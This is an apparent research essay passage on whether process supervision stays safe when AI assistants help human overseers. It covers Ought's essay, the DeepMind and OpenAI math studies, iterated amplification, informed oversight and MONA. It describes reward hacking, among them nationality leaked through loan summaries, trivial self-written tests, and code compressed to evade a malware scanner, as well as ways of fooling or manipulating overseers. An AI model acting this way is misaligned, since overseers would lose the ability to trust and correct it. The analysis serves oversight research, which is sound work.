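# Process supervision with AI-assisted overseers: does the safety rationale survive?

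## Why supervising steps was thought safer, and why AI assistance came in

In process supervision, someone trains or judges an AI system by giving feedback on each step of its work, according to whether the step is a good one to take. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers began comparing the two methods on mathematics problems in the early 2020s. Process supervision was attractive partly for safety, because a person could read the steps and see whether they made sense. This safety benefit is less certain once the steps become too long or too specialised for a person to judge alone and AI assistants help judge them.

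An experiment in *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on training methods by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, illustrates the difference. A model reviews loan applications in two steps. First it rewrites the application as a summary that leaves out the applicant's nationality. Then it accepts or rejects the application after seeing only the summary. One invented applicant is a 38-year-old Welsh teacher who wants to borrow $5,000, earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. That leaves her $355 a year, so a careful lender could hesitate.

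Under outcome supervision, the lender waits to see how the loan turns out and rewards or penalises the model for both steps together. Under process supervision, someone checks that the summary is accurate and leaves out nationality, then checks that the decision follows from the summary. To make the choice between the two matter, the experimenters built data in which the correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeds expenses) 70% of the time and with the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. A model rewarded on results can therefore earn more reward by using the summary to pass nationality to the decision step, which the lender does not want.

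The overseer is the source of the feedback, which can be a loan officer, another model, or the two together. A step is legible if a human can follow it and see why it is reasonable. A paragraph on the teacher's income and job is legible to any loan officer, but a string of four hundred numbers representing the same application would not be, even if it led to better decisions.

### The general argument

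Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the general case in April 2022 in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay for Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit. They said almost nothing in it was new and gave most of the credit to the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

Stuhlmüller and Byun began with how people come to trust things they have never seen work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to function because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, and will never have a known answer to check against. Stuhlmüller and Byun put MuZero, a system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data, at the other end of the spectrum. MuZero has a part that looks like a model of the world, but training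 tunes all its parts together for expected reward, so that part need not represent the game in a way people could interpret. To build a process-based system, a designer has to break a long task into short pieces that each make sense alone, so that people can demonstrate or judge them.

The essay gives two reasons for supervising steps. The first is usefulness. A forecast about the next thirty years yields no outcome data in time to train on, so an overseer can judge it only by the quality of its reasoning. The second is safety. Designers cannot write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they use proxies, which do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems get more capable, they work to raise the proxy, by corrupting a sensor or an institution if that is easier. Behaviour that scores well but that the designers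 would reject if they understood it is usually called reward hacking. One example is a loan model that hides nationality in a clean-looking summary. A system cannot game an outcome measure that the overseer never consults.

Stuhlmüller and Byun held that the argument works if people understand each component's role and have reasons to think the component will fill it. Failing that, they allowed that a component might be "constructed and understood by something whose behavior we understood". Their condition therefore left room for AI systems in the chain of understanding from the start.

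Stuhlmüller and Byun also gave the example of a system that advises a business on trades and hiring. In the process-based version, a human supervisor uses AI tools to judge each proposal thoroughly before anyone acts on it. In a variant, a black-box predictor of long-term results chooses among proposals that look equally good to the supervisor. They placed this variant halfway towards outcome supervision. They gave no test for when a supervisor's tools have in effect become a black-box predictor, but there was little need for one in 2022.

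### Two experiments on mathematics

Later that year, DeepMind published the first careful measurements in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the model gives the wrong number. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one step of the reasoning is wrong. They cared about trace error for safety reasons, because it measures the faulty reasoning that checking only the final answer would miss.

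In their most outcome-based version, the model trained on whichever of its own solutions reached the correct number. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also tried adding a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions, to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The reward model in the table learned only from whether final answers were right.

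| Training | Choice among attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training give nearly equal results on final answers, but not on reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers gave the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning included the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

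The size of the gap is uncertain. Human raters checked 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. The 11.4% figure likewise ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. The direction of the gap fits the other results, but the raters disagreed even about steps in primary-school arithmetic, and they may disagree more about harder steps.

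The researchers were surprised that the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own answer-based training labels only 77% of the time. When they trained the outcome-based model on this reward model's scores instead of on final answers, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warned against drawing broad conclusions from this. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so the answer gives a good deal of information about the steps. In other tasks a bad step can improve the result, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report. This also happens in the loan data, where a summary that leaks nationality makes decisions more accurate.

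They also distinguished two ways of scoring intermediate steps. A person may judge the steps themselves, or may defer to how such steps have tended to turn out. Both methods produce one score per step, so whether supervision is process-based depends on the overseer's basis for the scores, not on how many there are.

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, returned to the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labour. Their labellers went through solutions to problems from MATH, a more challenging collection, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping for the most part at the first bad one. The result was a set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. From it the researchers trained a process reward model, a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Its score for a whole solution is the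 probability that every step is correct, which they computed by multiplying the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A ten-step solution whose steps each get 0.95 thus scores about 0.60, and one doubtful step pulls the whole product down.

In the test of the process reward model, a generator based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the reward model picked one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well above the rate for a reward model trained on outcomes. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

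The comparison was not yet fair because the two reward models had been trained on different data. A fair one needed many more labels than anyone could afford to buy from people, so for their smaller experiments Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. If it gave a step more than a 20% chance of being wrong, they counted the step as wrong. Small reward models trained on these step labels outperformed those trained on whole-solution labels, whether the whole-solution labels came from the large model or from an answer key.

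One of the founding experiments for process supervision therefore already relied on a model's judgment of steps. This was a reasonable research shortcut, because the large model had learned from human labels and a person who knew the mathematics could check any of its judgments. Some of those judgments were wrong. In one probability problem, Alice moves a ball to Bob's bag and Bob moves one back. The process reward model accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up matching, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from.

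OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, argued that process supervision helps alignment because it directly rewards a chain of thought that humans endorse and is more likely to produce reasoning that people can interpret. The safer method also performed better, which OpenAI called a negative alignment tax, so developers would have no commercial reason to avoid it. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far these results would apply beyond mathematics.

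The evidence for these claims is uneven. The experiments show that step labels produce a more accurate reward model for mathematics, but not that a system trained on that reward model comes to reason as people would wish. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the generator and only selected among the solutions it wrote. The human labels were also not fully independent of outcomes, because labellers could see the correct final answer while judging the steps, to help them clear up their own misunderstandings.

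### Four claims in one rationale

The essay and the two papers give several reasons for thinking it safer to supervise steps, without clearly separating them. The distinctions matter here because AI assistance may undermine some of these reasons but not others.

(a) *A human understands each step.* The loan officer reads the summary, sees what it includes and why, and approves it on that basis. Uesato and colleagues expected this to help people detect systems that use deceptive or unethical means to reach results that look appealing.

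(b) *Nothing rewards gaming the result.* If the officer scores the summary before anyone knows how the loan turned out, the model earns no extra reward when a hidden hint about nationality leads to a better decision. Uesato and colleagues described an assistant that gradually shifts its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Training on total satisfaction would reinforce the shift, while training on ratings of each action's merits would not. Advocates of myopic training, in which each step earns only its own score, base most of their safety case on this claim.

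(c) *Errors can be located, and small steps limit harm.* Lightman and colleagues observed that most of a model's solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake. Marking a whole solution wrong therefore gives little information, whereas labelling each step shows where the mistake is. Farquhar and colleagues add that bad behaviour within a single step is often easier to detect and prevent than bad behaviour spread over several. This holds only if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

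(d) *The system learns habits that people endorse.* A model rewarded for fair summaries practices writing them, and the hope is that it will keep doing so when an application is unusual or nobody is checking. OpenAI argued for this claim most strongly, although the early experiments tested it less than the others.

One of these can hold without the others. A loan officer may read and understand every summary, which satisfies (a), but still lose (b) if their scores drift towards the kinds of summary that preceded repaid loans. A scoring model that is never given repayment records might satisfy (b) even if no human can follow it, so that (a) fails. Part of (c) can also hold without the rest, since a judge can point to the faulty step without being able to explain the fault.

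### The limit set by human endorsement

Supervising steps also limits a system's capability. If the overseer rewards only steps that a human can endorse, the system learns only such steps and stops improving when it reaches the limits of human judgment.

The standard example is move 37 in the second game of Go between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game they saw that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by how good they looked in advance would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight, and AlphaGo shows that training on results will lead a system outside that area. This is welcome in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the measure of success has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands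 might be a discovery or might exploit those flaws, and people can't generally rely on being able to tell which.

Training on human approval limits a system to what people can recognise as good. This ceiling is higher than the one set by imitation, which limits a system to what people do, because recognising good work is often easier than doing it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that approval-trained systems could still exceed human performance. In some fields, though, the ceiling is low. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of computer chips, where a designer can optimise a layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but judging each step of the layout requires detailed expert knowledge.

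Judging steps seems to be hard for people even in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues threw out about a fifth of their step annotations because raters disagreed too much or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

Suppose the loan applicant is a shipping group with forty subsidiaries instead of the teacher. A useful summary of its accounts involves judgments about leases, currency hedges and debts between the subsidiaries, so the loan officer cannot tell whether step one was done well. If she refuses to approve what she cannot follow, the lender loses business to a less cautious competitor. She could instead go by whether such loans were repaid, but then the lender is back to supervising outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun foresaw this commercial pressure, since training a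 whole system end to end nearly always improves the chosen metric but makes the parts lose their separate meanings. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Ought's essay doubted that the people running a real system would resist that pressure.

Cost is another reason to use AI assistance. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central challenge for process reward models as getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation, and it surveys several methods that generate the labels automatically.

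To remedy this, Uesato and colleagues proposed using machines to improve human understanding. An amplified overseer is a human working with AI assistants, able to judge more than the human could alone. Uesato and colleagues pointed in particular to iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard judgment into parts that assistants can handle, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a human judge. With the shipping group, one assistant might reconcile the debts between subsidiaries while another looked for omissions in the summary, and the officer would use both findings to score the step. Farquhar and colleagues call this widening the spotlight, and doubt that it will widen far enough to cover everything a system trained on results might find.

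Assisted oversight has since moved from proposal to recommended practice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first includes amplified oversight and robust training. The second, monitoring and access control, is meant to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway.

But the assistants can give the officer very different kinds of output. One may point to a line in a subsidiary's accounts, which she can look up. Another may return only a score of 0.93. If she approves the step because of that score, the assistant is acting as an opaque judge, an AI model whose approval counts even though no human can follow its grounds. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to process reward models in general because a learned judge of steps can be gamed and is itself opaque. The paper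 promotes programmed checks as an alternative, which is a reason for it to state the objection strongly, but the objection doesn't depend on how well those checks work.

When a human approves a step with the help of AI assistants, does the approval still bring the safety benefits that motivated supervising steps? Or is the human trusting assistants whose judgments are opaque, much as one would trust a good final score?

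## The view that understanding can be passed up through assistants

Ought's essay allows a component to be understood by something other than a person, as long as people understand that something. Understanding would then pass up through the assistants. The loan officer handling the shipping group doesn't follow how an assistant reconciled the debts between two of its forty subsidiaries, but she understands what the assistant's job was and why its way of working suits that job. The assistant understands the same things about the helpers it used. If this holds at every level, she can base her approval of the summary on how the work was done, which she could not learn from a good final score.

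Ought illustrates the idea with a literature review. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements searches for studies, then asks whether each one is a randomised trial, has participants who resemble the person asking, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They drop the studies that fail and summarise the rest. A checker can take any single answer and say what would make it right or wrong. Ought thought a system could also take over choosing the questions.

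So people need an unbroken chain of reasons from the person at the top to the work at the bottom, but they don't need to stay close to the details. Defenders of this view have a specific proposal for building that chain.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano described a predecessor of the proposal in 2014. A person, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh's judgment therefore limits how well Arthur can act, and Arthur acts only as well as the weaker of the two.

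Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes a half-hearted worker, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who would correct it. Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh can prevent this by giving a fall into the river a much lower rating than a slow detour, which is easier if he knows what Arthur is considering and why.

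To raise the ceiling, Christiano proposed strengthening Hugh and Arthur together. People would start with a simple agent and a simple overseer, and each overseer would only have to recognise and approve the next improvement. He also wanted approval to govern Arthur's internal work. An agent that only maximises Hugh's final rating may find and take an action that Hugh rates highly by mistake. If Arthur also chooses each calculation because Hugh would endorse it, Arthur has no reason to look for Hugh's mistakes. Researchers dispute whether this kind of approval really differs from an ordinary reward. Christiano noted that an agent built from approved parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he considered this a feature.

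### Iterated amplification, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea of a growing overseer into a training procedure. H denotes the human and X the current model.

1. H takes a question and splits it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of X answer the sub-questions, and H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
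3. The developers train X to give H's combined answer directly from the question.
4. H goes back to step 1 with the improved X as a helper and can now manage harder questions.

At first X answers at random and H does all the work. X learns to copy H's answers to simple questions, H uses X's answers to work out slightly harder ones, and X learns to copy those too. H and the copies of X together continue to answer slightly better than X alone, so X always has something to learn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H.

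One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system, where data on long-term results would arrive ten years late. H could ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong. Helpers could split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The breakdown doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten helpers who together do 10% better than one alone. H also decides how to weigh cost against convenience, and the hope is that X learns such value judgments along with the facts.

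Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five puzzles with exact answers. A program that split questions by fixed rules replaced the human, and a second model learned to imitate it so that the researchers could consult the program less often.

| Task | What the model had to work out | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where an item ends up after up to 63 rounds of one fixed shuffle of 64 places | 7,000 |
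| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 linked definitions | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of 64 | 24,000 |
| Union find | The label of the cluster that contains a given point | 20,000 |

The shuffling task shows how the levels build on each other. To find where an item lands after 13 shuffles, the program queries X for its position after six, queries X again for where an item starting from there lands after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. It can handle two or three shuffles without help. Once X has copied those answers, the program can answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and eventually 63.

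X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples, while amplification required tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. A chain of delegation can therefore pass ability up without anyone supplying the right answer at the top. The experiments couldn't test whether it also passes up understanding, because the researchers had written correct splits in advance and no human took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

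### What the overseer has to know

Amplification is meant to keep the overseer stronger than the system it trains, X. The overseer consists of a human, H, and several copies of X, so it should be able to do whatever one copy can do and more. It is also much slower than X, which is the reason for training X. X may surpass every unaided human without ever surpassing its overseer. If X knew better than its overseer, the overseer would be partly guessing when it approved X's steps, and understanding would stop being passed up at that point.

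The premise is weakest at the start of the chain. The first models are weak, but so is an overseer helped only by them, and even a moderately capable training process might find something that neither can see. Defenders reply that people can inspect early models with interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network is computing. The first link then depends on those tools working, as well as on a person reading the steps.

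Even an overseer that is more capable than the system may lack a fact that the system has. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. B wants actions that do well by a standard U, and it rewards each action y with a score B(y). This score is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A if, roughly, A can't use what it knows to predict where the score will be wrong. If the score is efficient in this sense, A does best by U when it maximises its reward. *Informed oversight* says that B may fail to meet this condition even when it is smarter than A.

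Christiano's original example concerned plagiarised art. A judge with better taste than the painter may still praise a copy as original if only the painter has seen the source. Letting the judge see everything the painter saw would help there, but it isn't enough in general. In a later example, an agent defends a computer network against attackers. The overseer can look at the same traffic, but training may have made the agent sensitive to patterns the overseer doesn't recognise. If the overseer can't see why a defensive action would work, it won't reward the agent for using what it knows, and it may reward an action whose harm only the agent can foresee.

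The overseer needs to have the knowledge the system contains, but doesn't need to understand everything the system does or be able to reconstruct it. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Running a regression is far easier than designing the fitted formula by hand, yet the formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, whereas a large network trained on the same data might contain some.

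In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define an overseer that knows enough. Write E for our own expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those we can reasonably read into the system's workings. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if, for every bounded quantity Z and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[Z | Φ] = E[E₁[Z] | Φ]

Whatever we learn about the overseer's beliefs and those implicit in the model, we still go by the overseer's. Suppose Z is the share of its debt that the shipping group will fail to repay. The overseer expects 4%, and something in the model's workings amounts to an expectation of 9%. If the overseer dominates, we still expect 4% after hearing both figures. If the 9% makes us hesitate, we suspect that the model is using information the overseer has missed. Christiano calls an overseer universal if it dominates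 every computation it might have to judge, with its resources allowed to grow with the complexity of that computation.

The problem looks manageable when a model predicts well because it has learned rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying" and reasons from them. A team of humans who can see the training data could work out how well the rules explain it, conclude that the rules are probably true, and repeat the model's reasoning. The problem is harder if the model simulates a room atom by atom. The team must then find out how facts about atoms correspond to facts about people before it can learn what the simulation implies about the people in the room. Christiano suggests searching over possible correspondences and keeping those that explain what the team already knows.

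Christiano presented the definition as preliminary and wrote that none of the practical versions he listed would plausibly be universal without some additional mechanism. Dominance also depends on whose perspective is used, so an arrangement judged by Alice can't be universal for someone who doubts that Alice knows everything he knows. A loan officer with twenty years in shipping, for example, would have to believe that the overseers below her shared her knowledge of the trade. The essay explains clearly what inherited understanding would require, but gives no method known to achieve it.

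### Three links in the induction

The case for inheritance works like a proof by induction, in which a base case and a repeatable step together cover every level:

- Base case: people understand the first assistants.
- Combining: if people understand the assistants, they understand what a person concludes with the assistants' help.
- Copying: if people understand that combined process, they understand a model trained to reproduce its answers.

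The copying link is distinct from the first two because every round of amplification trains a new model. It is easy to overlook because it sounds like a repetition of them.

Combining answers can fail because errors accumulate. Suppose each answer relies on two answers from the level below, as in the shuffling task. If each copy introduces an error 1% of the time and any error spoils the result, then after five levels the model is right with probability 0.99³¹, or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, with the combined system slightly less accurate at each new depth than the model had been at the previous one. It still solved the tasks, so training must have kept the copying errors small.

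A person who checks answers before combining them can stop some errors from spreading. In the shortest-path task, the program gets the first point on the route from X, checks whether that point is next to the start, and returns a question mark instead of a distance if it isn't. An officer could likewise look up a debt in both subsidiaries' accounts before using an assistant's total. So the combining link can hold even when helpers are unreliable, at least where such checks exist.

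Copying raises a more serious problem. The officer had reasons to trust the slow process, in which assistants answered questions she could read and someone combined the answers. The new model produces an answer without those steps. Christiano and colleagues say that the breakdown into smaller questions is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the model's own procedure will generally look different. They consider this flexibility important because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than splitting it. But the new model resembles the process the officer understood only in its answers, so her evidence for trusting it is now a track record of agreement with that process on past questions. Two models with the same record could behave quite differently on unusual questions.

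Defenders reply that the officer can take any answer and have the question worked out again the slow way, with the sub-questions visible. This may expose a wrong answer, but when the two answers agree it doesn't show how the fast model reached its own. Defenders also propose that an amplified overseer examine the model's internals with interpretability tools during training. A model might acquire a harmful tendency gradually, over a series of versions that each look harmless. If this takes at least r rounds of training, an overseer built from an earlier, trusted version can inspect the next r − 1 versions together and have the developers retrain from the point where the tendency began. The scheme depends on knowing a lower bound on that number of rounds and on recognising the tendency in the internals, so informed oversight has to work first.

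Ought proposes instead to keep the structure when the system runs. In its example of a search engine, the designers break the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and train a separate network for each. The networks remain opaque, as Ought concedes, but each does one task and has little room for extensive hidden knowledge. This protects inheritance better than a single fast model does, because the officer's explanation still describes the system she is using.

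This approach is less efficient, and there is constant pressure to tune the parts together. Ought imagined that a process-based system could resist this pressure by having one part reject any change that made the roles of the others less clear. Ought acknowledged that this account depends on a fairly sharp distinction between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't.

### When everyone sees only a part

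Even without copying, it is possible that no one in a large tree of questions understands the conclusion as a whole. How serious this is depends on what each person in the tree can see.

A wide-view overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the material and as many of the helpers' answers as she can. She uses common sense and can notice when two findings don't fit together. But a misleading argument, a threat or other harmful text might manipulate her, and she could then pass the manipulation on to others through her answers. The more copies of the overseer a task uses, the more likely one of them is to go wrong.

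Christiano came to favour a narrow-view overseer for this reason. She sees only inputs from a limited set, small enough for people to check that nothing in it would corrupt her. She passes larger items on without looking at them. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe, which puts the limit somewhere between about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. Someone could in principle record her response to every permitted input and replace her with a lookup table.

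Christiano argued that people who each have a narrow view of a problem can still make difficult judgments together. In a game he played, two debaters try to persuade a judge about the contents of a picture. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought that the honest debater would win quite easily, and that a tree of narrow questions could therefore recognise the cat. But nobody in the tree looks at the picture and sees a cat. The tree relies on rules that people worked out beforehand, so it loses any skill they can't put into rules.

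Splitting a task can also produce a dangerous plan even when each question is reasonable. An assistant deciding what to do for a user might split the task into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" A human can understand both questions, but together they select an action that scores best on an approximate model of the user, which invites reward hacking. Someone has to look at how the two answers fit together to see the danger.

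*Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, lists independence as a property of a good breakdown, meaning that helpers can work on their parts without knowing the whole. Its main example is a book summariser built by Wu and colleagues in 2021. People wrote and compared summaries of short passages, a model learned from them, and the process continued with summaries of those summaries until it covered the book. Independence makes each judgment manageable, but whoever summarises chapter two may drop a remark that matters only because of chapter nineteen, and nobody working from the summaries will see that it is missing.

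Defenders can reply that large organisations already pass understanding up in this way. No employee of a shipping company understands every part of it, yet its directors can make informed decisions. Christiano and colleagues add that copies of a model have no office politics or conflicting incentives, since training gives them no aim beyond their assigned task. That holds if the training succeeds, and establishing whether it has is part of the overseer's job.

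A tree can also include questions about how its parts interact. Ten findings form only 45 pairs, but 10,000 form almost 50 million. Someone must then decide which pairs are worth asking about, which requires a sense of the whole.

### What an audit of the tree can find

Suppose the shipping group's summary rests on a tree of questions. The root question is whether the summary is fair. It splits into ten, each of those splits into ten, and this continues for four levels below the root:

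1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 questions

At fifteen minutes per question, a person would need about 2,800 hours to check them all, well over a working year. The officer instead checks a random 300, which takes 75 hours. We assume she recognises every fault she comes across.

If 1% of the answers are faulty, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one fault. Random auditing is therefore good at detecting widespread problems, such as an assistant misreading a common kind of lease. If she finds nothing, she can say with about 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the answers are faulty, which could still mean about a hundred faulty answers.

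Now suppose there is only one fault and the whole conclusion depends on it, perhaps a guarantee that makes one subsidiary liable for another's debts. If she samples 300 of the 11,111 questions, she has a 2.7% chance of including the question with the fault. For a 95% chance of finding it, she would have to check more than 10,500 questions.

An audit may still deter a fault that it seldom finds. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, an essay by William Saunders, proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection. If a model gains one unit of reward by hiding the guarantee and has a 2.7% chance of being caught, the penalty should be more than 37 units, so that hiding it loses reward on average. This works for actions the model knows are forbidden, but not for honest mistakes. It also requires some chance of detection, so no penalty is large enough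 if the officer wouldn't recognise the fault even when looking straight at it.

A guided search can do much better than a random one. If a second assistant suspects the guarantee, it can point to the relevant branch at each level, and the officer reaches the faulty answer after four choices, having read at most forty answers. This gives amplification an advantage over an opaque judge that returns 0.93, because a doubtful person can open the tree and keep asking why. Experiments on AI assistance can test how well people use such help.

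The officer can audit any part of the tree if each answer comes with grounds that she could follow on request. But for the summary to have been understood, she or someone else must have followed those grounds and seen how they support the conclusion. The inheritance argument establishes the ability to audit much more convincingly than it establishes understanding. The difference matters most when the fault is a missing question. If nobody asked whether the subsidiaries had guaranteed each other's debts, all 11,111 answers may be correct and every audit of them will find no error, but a person who understood the group's finances would ask about the guarantees.

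## The view that safety comes from withholding outcomes, not from human understanding

If the officer's safety depends on someone understanding the shipping group's accounts, a question nobody asked is a serious gap. Some researchers instead think safety depends mainly on claim (b), that the model gets no reward for gaming the result because it never gets credit for what happens after a step.

If this view is right, the officer can use AI assistants whose reasoning she can't follow, provided that she and the assistants judge each step in advance and never see how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA).

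MONA expresses doubt that AI assistants can extend human understanding far enough. Its method leaves that understanding as it is and tries to remove the model's incentives to act in ways humans don't understand.

### Two sources of foresight

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Ordinarily each action gets credit for the rewards that come after it as well as for its own. In state sᵢ, training favours the action aᵢ that maximises

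r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops everything inside the brackets and adds a score from the overseer, so that training favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term rewards the action's immediate results. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Without approval, a myopic agent would be useless for many jobs. In the loan task, it would have no reason to write a helpful summary, because the reward for a good decision arrives one step later.

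An agent can learn to act with the future in mind in two ways, which Farquhar and colleagues call foresight-via-optimisation and foresight-via-reward. With foresight-via-optimisation, later rewards pass back to the actions that led to them, so training can produce a long plan that works for reasons nobody has thought of. With foresight-via-reward, an action gets credit for its future usefulness only if an overseer predicted it. An agent trained this way can still follow long plans, including ones no human would have invented, if it can explain them well enough to win approval along the way.

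The overseer may use almost anything to make the prediction except the real result of the action. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent's own explanation, thousands of hours of human research or an AI model's assessment. One co-author would relax the rule slightly for an agent that books restaurant tables online. He would let the overseer see the page that loads after each click, to avoid silly mistakes such as approving a click on "Menu" when the agent needed "Book".

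Both halves of the method are necessary. As *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) points out, an agent with a short horizon can still stumble on a hack that is rewarded immediately, while an agent that plans many steps ahead can influence the source of its approval. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps. For example, leaking nationality into a loan summary brings no reward unless the decision step uses it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to get a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly.

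### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues made the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if arrows lead from the agent's action, through that thing, to a score used in its training.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper compares the agent's incentives under ordinary RL and MONA. Under ordinary RL, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the task. The reward from each of those states counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, only an action's immediate reward and its approval count. The agent has an incentive to control those two scores and the state its action directly produces, but not any later states or rewards.

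In the step that summarises the shipping group's accounts, the model therefore has an incentive to influence the summary and the officer's opinion of it, but not the loan decision or how well that decision turns out.

The theorem holds as long as the overseer's approval doesn't depend on later events. The proof doesn't depend on the overseer's understanding, so the approval could come from a loan officer, a committee, a language model or a table of numbers. This is the best argument for accepting an AI-assisted overseer. The protection also covers tricks that the overseer has never imagined. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that earns money by using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers train the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, it may learn to compress the code to evade the scanner and keep the profits.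 Under MONA, it would learn to do so only if the overseer rated compressing the code as a better step than not compressing it. An overseer who had never thought about compression would have no reason to rate it higher.

The theorem also shows that the protection does not extend to approval, which the agent has an incentive to control. The agent therefore has a reason to make each step look as good as possible.

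### The same feedback, with and without later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In each, they gave the same step feedback to agents trained with MONA and agents trained with ordinary RL. The two groups differed only in whether later rewards passed back to earlier steps.

The first setting was a coding task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Given a problem in plain English, the model wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output, and then a program. The reward for the program depended on the share of those tests it passed. A separate copy of Flash graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. If the task is to count certain items in a list, for example, the model can write correct tests that all use an empty list, then pass every one with a program that always returns zero.

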